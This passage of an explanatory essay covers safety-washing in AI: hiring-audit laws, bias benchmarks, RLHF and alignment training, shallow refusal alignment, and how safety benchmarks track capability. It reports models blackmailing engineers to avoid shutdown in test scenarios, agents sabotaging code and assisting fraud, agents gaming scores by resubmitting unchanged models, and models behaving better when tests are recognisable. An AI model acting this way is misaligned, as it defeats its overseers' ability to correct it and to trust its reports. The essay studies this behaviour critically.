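Even a good ratio might be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an employer's software advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants don't state their race. If all of them are Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6, if the software rejected them all, to about 1.27, if it advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed enough data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with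 missing data probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores. Employers can also pool their data, so a company may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. For software that gives scores, auditors calculate what share of each group scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, this measure can miss a large disparity, because two groups with nearly equal shares above the median can have very different shares in the top 5%.

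Companies nevertheless made sweeping claims about these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. This is safety-washing in the everyday sense, even if the vendor believed the claim. US regulators took action against the face-recognition company IntelliVision over a similar claim. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

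### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

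The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Applicants most need help in these cases because they don't know there is anything to complain about. Wright and colleagues had pointed out that enforcement depended on complaints, and they knew of none.

The city agency has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* predicts stricter enforcement as a result. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies, also reported in *Don't Try This In New York City* (November 2026) that the agency had more money and staff and was paying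 attention to decisions made by AI.

Federal and some state governments have moved in opposite directions on disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That December, New York State wrote disparate-impact claims into its human rights law. Illinois has gone further than New York City by prohibiting the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, so an employer there can't satisfy the law just by publishing a poor audit result.

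Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits will not produce accountability on their own and need clear standards and a regulator. New York's experience supports this. The audits still had some value, because they provided the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues criticised. But they can't show whether the law reduced discrimination, because nobody knows how the employers that published nothing treated their applicants.

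### Bias tests for language models

Chatbots are harder to audit than hiring software because they write text instead of giving a score. A standard bias test might have a model complete a sentence about a nurse and count how often it writes "she". In work published in 2025, the statistician Kristian Lum and colleagues compared the results of such tests with the same models' behaviour in longer tasks, like writing bedtime stories and language exercises, and found no significant correlation. Someone who used the short tests to pick the least biased model for the longer tasks would have done no better than chance.

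In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied decisions about people by asking several leading models which job candidates to interview. Instructions to avoid bias worked when the prompt was simple, but stopped working once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, with the models favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

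Many people would have predicted bias in the other direction, which is a good reason to measure it in the setting where a company will use the model. Even a bias score that is completely independent of a model's general ability could fail to predict how the model will treat applicants at a particular firm. Companies should therefore not present a good score on a sentence-completion test as evidence of fair hiring.

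Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps to under 2.5% in every case, and usually to under 1%, by altering the models' internal representations of race and sex. This requires access to a model's inner workings, so an employer that rents a closed model can't do it without the provider's help.

### Cases where measurement reduced bias

Defenders of fairness work can point to audits that led companies to improve their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's software misclassified roughly 21% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, the figure was below 2%, and two other companies named in the first audit had also improved a great deal. Amazon's software, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned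 women. This comparison suggests that naming companies prompted them to improve, although more accurate software can still serve a harmful purpose.

The clearest case for a fairness constraint is Meta's system for housing ads. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of using software that considered race and sex when deciding which users saw these ads, and Meta settled. It paid $115,054, the largest penalty the law then allowed but a trivial sum for a company of its size. It also agreed to stop offering a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build, under court supervision, a system to reduce disparities in who saw the ads.

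Meta's system compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone the advertiser was willing to reach. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 35% of the views, the system narrows the gap by changing how much it bids to show the ad to different users. Meta doesn't ask users for their race, so it estimates the racial make-up of an audience from information such as surnames and locations, and uses differential privacy to limit how much the estimates reveal about any one person.

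The settlement required the gap to be no more than 10% by the end of 2023 for 91.7% of the housing ads it covered when comparing the sexes, and for 81% when comparing racial groups. An outside reviewer checked Meta's figures. Local Law 144 has no such target, and no court monitors each employer's progress.

Meta could equalise the shares of men and women who see an ad without showing it to more women. Suppose an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women from an evenly balanced audience. Meta could show it to 100 more women and 100 fewer men, but it would also pass if it showed the ad to only 400 of each, which would benefit no woman. Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues tested Meta's system by buying real ads. They reported in 2025 that it reduced the disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person. An advertiser with a fixed budget therefore reached fewer people, so some users may have missed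 housing ads they would have seen before.

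## Alignment training as a safety measure and a product improvement

Alignment training usually makes a company's product better, whereas Meta's fairness system made housing ads more expensive to run. The training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to burgle a house also helps it write a good cover letter, so an observer can't tell from the training alone whether the company is trying to improve safety or increase sales.

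### How a model learns what people prefer

A newly built language model, or base model, only continues text. If you ask it how to fix a dripping tap, it might add three more questions about plumbing, because the web is full of lists of questions. Developers usually turn it into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
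2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the better answer from each pair.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
4. The assistant writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the third step, the scores have to predict people's choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is

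1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

An answer with a score of 3 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 about 88% of the time. In the fourth step, the program maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving far from the model that the first step produced. Without the penalty, the assistant could start giving strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant using the comparisons themselves.

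The simplest form of alignment training does not separate safety from quality. If one rater prefers a refusal over burglary instructions and another prefers a clear recipe over a muddled one, both choices feed into the same score.

Developers can also write down how the model should behave. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that do this. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and further training reinforces those principles with feedback from an AI instead of a person. In deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. Outsiders can understand published principles more easily than a reward model, which encodes preferences only as millions of numbers, but they still have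 to test whether the model follows those principles.

### The commercial charge

Companies would do most alignment training even if they didn't care about safety, because few customers would pay for a chatbot that answers questions with more questions. It therefore does badly on the profit criterion. Critics add that "aligned" often just means "does what customers prefer", and that a more useful model attracts more users and investment, which speeds up the deployment of systems that nobody fully understands.

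Some critics accuse companies of "align-washing", by which they mean using alignment work to look safety-conscious, avoid stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers. One critic complained that a careers site listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including some in product management and IT support. The careers site chose that label, so the listing is weak evidence of how the companies describe themselves, but it does show how a company's reputation for safety can extend to jobs that have little to do with safety.

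RLHF makes a model better at whatever the raters reward. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a LessWrong post that defends alignment training, pointed out that RLHF can serve either side of a conflict. A website could use it to train a moderator that removes spam, and a spammer could use it to train a bot that people fall for.

### Christiano's defence and the argument over ChatGPT

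In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solution and watched how it fails. Many of the more ambitious proposals also need a model to learn from expensive human judgements, so RLHF gave researchers practice with components of those proposals.

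Christiano also answered the objection that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems closer. In early 2023 he thought that RLHF mattered little to companies' income, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway. In a footnote he added much later, he made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

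A commenter was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT alone had brought the equivalent of $10 billion in extra AI investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was a convenient chat product and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. When the commenter put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5%. He estimated that without its release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

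They had little evidence for any of these numbers. The closest they had to a test was a comparison of two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. But OpenAI had apparently trained the first on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so the comparison shows at most what reinforcement learning added and is weak evidence about the commercial value of human feedback as a whole.

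The commenter argued more convincingly that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, its inventors deserve little blame for speeding up AI and little credit for making it safer. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently still matters, but that is true of the harm as well as the benefit.

Christiano wrote that improving RLHF isn't automatically "alignment", and that researchers should justify each project by arguing that it addresses an important failure.

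### When safety pays for itself

An "alignment tax" is what developers give up by making an AI system aligned instead of building an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this tax can be negative, meaning that the safer system is also more capable. Companies then adopt the safety measure without needing to be persuaded. The post gives RLHF as an early example, but concedes to critics that the leading companies probably adopted it to stay competitive. It also calls safety-washing a real concern and expresses doubt that RLHF will work for much more powerful systems.

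The argument has some support among specialists. The post describes a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance AI's abilities. However, people who do such research have a reason to think it acceptable.

One commenter objected that the post had treated two kinds of training as one. Rewarding helpful answers makes a model more useful, but rewarding refusals doesn't, and users often complain about refusals. If raters stopped preferring harmless answers, the model would probably become even more useful. On this view, the safety training still makes the model less useful, but the gains from rewarding helpful answers hide the loss.

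Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI have since trained two models with equal computing power. One used only ordinary reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations that rewarded "beneficial traits" such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on three. It also scored 30.5% on a set of software engineering tasks, compared with 23.4% for the first. The added conversations made it refuse more everyday requests (2.7%, against 1.5% for the first), but the researchers found no loss of ability.

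OpenAI then trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits had improved on seven. This is the best evidence against treating "aligned" and "does what customers want" as the same thing. It also weakens any company's claim that a model trained mainly to please its users is safer. Other groups need to repeat the experiment, because OpenAI used its own models and some of its own private tests.

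### Safety in the first few words

Alignment training changes how chatbots answer harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of a small Llama 2 model. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the aligned version gave none.

But much of this difference came from how the answers began. The aligned model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1%, although it had received no safety training. This happens because a base model writes a plausible continuation of the text so far, and people who have just refused a request rarely go on to fulfil it.

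Qi and colleagues also found that the two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that. This is consistent with how the training works. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so the training has little chance to correct what would follow. If something gets such a model past its opening refusal, the rest of the answer may be almost as harmful as the base model's.

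These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since found ways to extend the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, in three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as standard DPO did, by its measure of total suppression. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The measurements stopped at the 128th token, about a paragraph in, and used requests similar to those in training.

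*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that even ordinary aligned models contain a usable signal of harmfulness further into an answer. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The longer the harmful answer was, the more clearly this activity distinguished it from a harmless one. So the weakness that Qi and colleagues found may lie less in detecting harmful content than in whether that detection affects the model's next word.

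### From chatbots to agents

Safety training can also fail to carry over to new kinds of work. In tests using fictional scenarios in 2025, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. They concluded that the safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of chats, while the tests had the model act as an agent using software tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding that standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent.

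Anthropic's researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios resembling the tests, all showing good behaviour. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more such examples. Another dataset, in which the model advised users facing temptation rather than facing it itself, achieved the same with roughly a twenty-eighth as much text.

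Kutasov and colleagues prefer the advice dataset because training on near copies of a test can make the test a poor measure of how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on such copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If a company published only the blackmail figure, its claim would be accurate, but its customers would get the wrong idea of how the model behaves in other situations.

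In 2023, Christiano rejected the objection that RLHF "covers up problems". He replied that researchers could still study models without RLHF, and that people would find other quick fixes anyway. The Sonnet 4.5 result shows that this covering up can happen, but it also partly supports his reply, because the researchers noticed the problem by testing the model on something else.

Broader training seems to carry over better. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model with beneficial-trait conversations about health alone, and it did better than the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, including a test for cheating on programming tasks. But new failures keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents.

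A more basic doubt is whether reward can teach good conduct. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that alignment training selects for "conditional compliance" and cannot instil norms. A model might, for example, learn to behave only when misconduct would reduce its reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to address a related worry, that their model had merely become better at recognising tests. It beat the ordinary model on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, but by an average of 3.6 points, well below the 9.1 across all the tests. Perhaps real conversations leave less to improve, or perhaps the model does behave better when a test is recognisable as one, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out.

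### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents did the alignment research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, power seeking and made-up claims, as well as social bias and privacy violations, which some people would not call alignment problems.

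Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

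The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers used a geometric mean to combine the benchmarks, which gives zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

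According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved a benchmark not disclosed to the agents, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. These results are fairly good evidence of real changes in behaviour, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure.

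The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison.

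They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. Anthropic called the new method "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its usual procedure. That is an overstatement, because Sonnet 5 had optimised directly for that audit, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the usual procedure has to cover far more than ten faults. Chen and colleagues also warn that their finding doesn't apply directly to alignment overall.

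The study's wording varies between versions. The abstract of Anthropic's PDF, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the methods as "preserving general capability". The version whose title includes "Well-characterized" but not "Reliably" uses "largely preserving". "Largely preserving" fits the evidence better, since the capability check covered only three benchmarks and allowed small losses.

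Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also can't work on a fault that has no benchmark, so faults that are rare, or that appear only in more powerful models, may be the last they work on.

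### Claims a company can defend

A company can truthfully say that alignment training makes its chatbot refuse many harmful requests that a base model would answer, and that training against known faults often reduces those faults with little loss of ability.

Alignment training is weak evidence that a company puts safety first, because the company would need most of it just to have a product. The extra refusals in OpenAI's experiment would be slightly better evidence, since they make the model a little less pleasant to use.

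A company that says "our model is aligned" is claiming too much. A company that sells an agent should report how often the agent misbehaved while using tools and whether the tests resembled its training. Without the second fact, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate would have looked excellent.

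## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Stronger models do better on most tests, so a model can score well on a safety test without training on near copies of it. If a company builds a larger model that scores higher on a safety benchmark, it can truthfully report the improvement without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues tried to find out which benchmarks allow this.

### How to measure the overlap

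They started with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 ability tests, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they calculated the table's first principal component. This is the set of weights, one for each test, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. A model's capability score is its weighted total,

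*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

where each *z* is a rescaled test result and each *w* is that test's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, a model that was one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B, the strongest of the 26 chat models, scored 4.85, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model scored −7.56. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, because a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others.

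The last step compares two rankings of the same models, by capability score and by score on a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the rankings are identical, ρ is 1, and if one is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1. Take five models and two imaginary safety benchmarks:

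| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Σ*d*² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Rank on benchmark X | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Rank on benchmark Y | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 22 | −0.1 |

A company that made its model more capable could expect to move up on benchmark X but would have no reason to expect this on benchmark Y. Ren and colleagues call ρ the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage, so benchmark X has a capabilities correlation of 90%. This means that the two rankings are very similar, not that ability explains 90% of safety.

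### Bias tests and alignment tests

These are some of their results for chat models. They scored every benchmark so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
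| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ Disambiguated | Answering questions about people when the text contains the answer | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Declining to guess about people when the text doesn't contain the answer | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
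| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation with general capability below 40% as low. The 12 capability tests had correlations of 61.5% to 89.7% with the capability score calculated from them, and ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with it about as strongly as those tests did. Replacing the capability score with training compute changed the four highest correlations by less than two percentage points. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked general capability closely.

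Most of the bias tests were less open to this kind of safety-washing than the "alignment" tests. Ren and colleagues use "alignment" here to mean that people like a model's answers, and people like answers from capable models. The correlation with general capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A company could expect to raise its scores on both just by spending more on training, but not its score on CrowS-Pairs, a bias test.

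This complicates Vaintrob's complaint that companies say "safety" when they mean a model that is unbiased and not hateful. She may be right that bias has little to do with catastrophe, but a better score on most of these bias tests is harder to attribute to scale than a better score on MT-Bench.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether it tracks general capability. Researchers use "adversarial robustness" to describe both ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models of around 2019, and tests of resistance to jailbreaks written by humans. ANLI had a correlation of 81.5% with general capability, while resistance to these jailbreaks had a correlation of −31.4%. Ren and colleagues note that ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while the sycophancy benchmark tests how it behaves. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely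 to track capability, since someone can know what is right and not do it. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation.

### Google DeepMind and BBQ

BBQ, the best-known bias benchmark discussed here, has ambiguous and disambiguated questions. In an ambiguous question, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and be asked who is strong. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype. In the disambiguated version, the text contains the answer and the model only has to find it. BBQ includes these questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

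Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nonetheless used BBQ Disambiguated as a safety metric in its 2024 paper on the Gemma models and pointed to the models' higher performance on it. They call this a mistake that prominent developers often make, and take it as a warning that companies will ignore a creator's instructions for using a benchmark.

The disambiguated questions can reveal some bias, because a model might answer from a stereotype instead of the text. But a model with poor reading comprehension will also get them wrong, and better comprehension is the likelier reason for a rise in the score. Readers could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about why Google DeepMind's numbers improved, even if the numbers are correct. This example doesn't show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

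### The Brier score

The Brier score mixes safety with ability in a single number. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration matters for safety because a doctor using the model needs to know when to doubt it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

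If a model has confidence *c* in a group of answers and gets a share *a* of them right, its Brier score for that group is

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part measures calibration. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as an already fairly accurate model becomes more accurate, whatever its confidence.

Suppose a cautious model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. An overconfident model is always 99% confident but right only 90% of the time, so it makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies. Its Brier score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower Brier scores are better, so the overconfident model does much better on a measure that researchers use for calibration.

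Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on the same questions. (They reversed the Brier scores so that higher was better, and used accuracy here instead of the capability score.) When they measured only calibration, the correlation fell to 20.1%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation between calibration and accuracy was 47.9%, above their 40% threshold. They still accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy then changes little.

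Chat models had an average calibration error 11.5% higher than base models. The Brier score would tend to hide this difference because it also depends on accuracy. Anyone who saw only that Brier scores were improving might think that newer models were better calibrated when they had only learned more answers.

### What a low correlation leaves open

A low correlation with general capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety. A useless test that gave each model a random score would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues say that their bias results don't establish the quality of the bias tests.

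The sample was also small. With 26 independent models, a correlation anywhere between about −39% and 39% could plausibly arise by chance, and these models weren't independent, since eight were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. The three low correlations for bias benchmarks all fall within that range. Two of them changed sign between base and chat models, with BBQ Ambiguous going from 30.8% to −37.3% and CrowS-Pairs from −31.6% to 28.5%. The difference between MT-Bench and CrowS-Pairs is large, but the one between Chatbot Arena (62.1%) and Discrim-Eval (33.2%) could be due to chance.

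The claim that around half of safety benchmarks track ability also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA, which most people would call a science exam, is on the list because its creators hoped researchers would use it to study how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Later researchers have classified some of these tests differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA as half of its measure of general knowledge. If critics count an exam as a safety benchmark, it is no surprise that it tracks ability. The finding is more damaging for tests such as TruthfulQA, which researchers cite as evidence of honesty.

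Commenters on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarising the paper, raised another problem. One pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so a correlation might reflect the safety training. A company could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. A co-author agreed that the correlation depends on the models and doesn't show that capability causes the safety score, but still thought it a practical starting point for working out which problems will persist as models grow.

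The commenter's first point implies that a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can be a sign that earlier safety work succeeded. The post says the ideal is to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that each stronger model is automatically safer. If researchers found such a method for jailbreaks and every company adopted it, jailbreak resistance would rise with capability, and the jailbreak benchmark would begin to look like a tool for safety-washing. Researchers can't tell from the correlation alone whether this has happened or the benchmark never measured safety.

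Another commenter asked why the paper relied on correlation rather than on how much a score rises. If five models of increasing ability score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 on a safety test, the correlation is perfect, but no company could advertise a gain of 0.4 points as a breakthrough. The author largely accepted this. So a benchmark is most useful for safety-washing when its score rises reliably and steeply with ability.

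### Safety gains that come from scale

A safety improvement that comes from using a larger model is still real. If a chatbot gives fewer wrong drug doses because it knows more medicine, fewer patients come to harm. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should spend their limited time and money on problems that won't shrink as companies build stronger models.

That is sensible advice for grantmakers, but the paper's recommendation to companies is stricter: developers should avoid claiming improved safety unless safety has improved more than ability. Under this rule, the maker of the medical chatbot couldn't call it safer, even if it could prove that errors had fallen. A better rule would let the company report the fall in errors but not credit it to safety research.

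A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence about total risk, because scale makes some dangers worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than the older GPT-2, which couldn't help anyone design a weapon. The WMDP results fit this, since the same increase in ability that improved TruthfulQA scores also gave models more knowledge that could help an attacker.

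*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) acknowledges a possible defence of the overlap, that capability and safety really are closely linked, but cites Ren and colleagues' worry that blurring the two can hide biases and other faults that persist while overall ability improves. The defence also helps companies less than it seems to, because if ability brings both benefits and dangers, a company that reports only the benchmarks that improve leaves out the dangers.

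### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now old. The nearest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, in which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 ability and safety benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks because the top models scored hardly better than the typical one, and another four because the results depended on how models formatted their answers. In one of the second four, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-word answer such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

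Desai and colleagues examined whether tests meant to measure the same quality rank models in the same order. Safety tests often did not, and benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content frequently had correlations near or below zero with other benchmarks for the same quality. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with ability was negative, so more capable models did worse.

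They also looked at individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted models' answers using one underlying trait for both benchmarks, and then using a separate trait for each. If separate traits hardly improve the predictions, the benchmarks may be measuring the same thing. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, separate traits improved predictions by an average of 0.012, both for pairs of ability tests and for pairs that combined an ethics test with an ability test. This supports what Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS.

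Their results for bias are less favourable than those from 2024. They found that BBQ accuracy, averaged over ambiguous and disambiguated questions, tracks scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Someone who picks John in the gym question may be prejudiced or may reason poorly, and the score doesn't separate the two. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies have reported in recent commercial releases. This practice resembles Google DeepMind's mistake with Gemma.

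Another bias test, from a collection called DecodingTrust, asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details that include race and sex. A model scores better if its predictions are more equal across groups. Desai and colleagues found that this test tracks knowledge more than bias, with more knowledgeable models scoring worse. They suggest that a model that knows more about real inequality predicts larger gaps and so looks more biased. The test measures demographic parity, so it has the same conflict with accuracy.

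The two studies agree more than they appear to. A bias test can correlate only modestly with general capability, as Ren and colleagues found, and even more weakly with other bias tests. In that case, a company couldn't easily raise its score by scaling, but it would still be unclear what the score measures.

Refusal tests are the main exception. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and treating the two tendencies as separate traits improved predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. So a company that reports a high refusal rate should also report how often its model refuses harmless requests.

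Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and their findings held for both groups. This is good evidence that the pattern also holds for models newer than those in the original study. But they analyzed the later models as one group, so the comparison can't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 behave differently.

### Tests for agents

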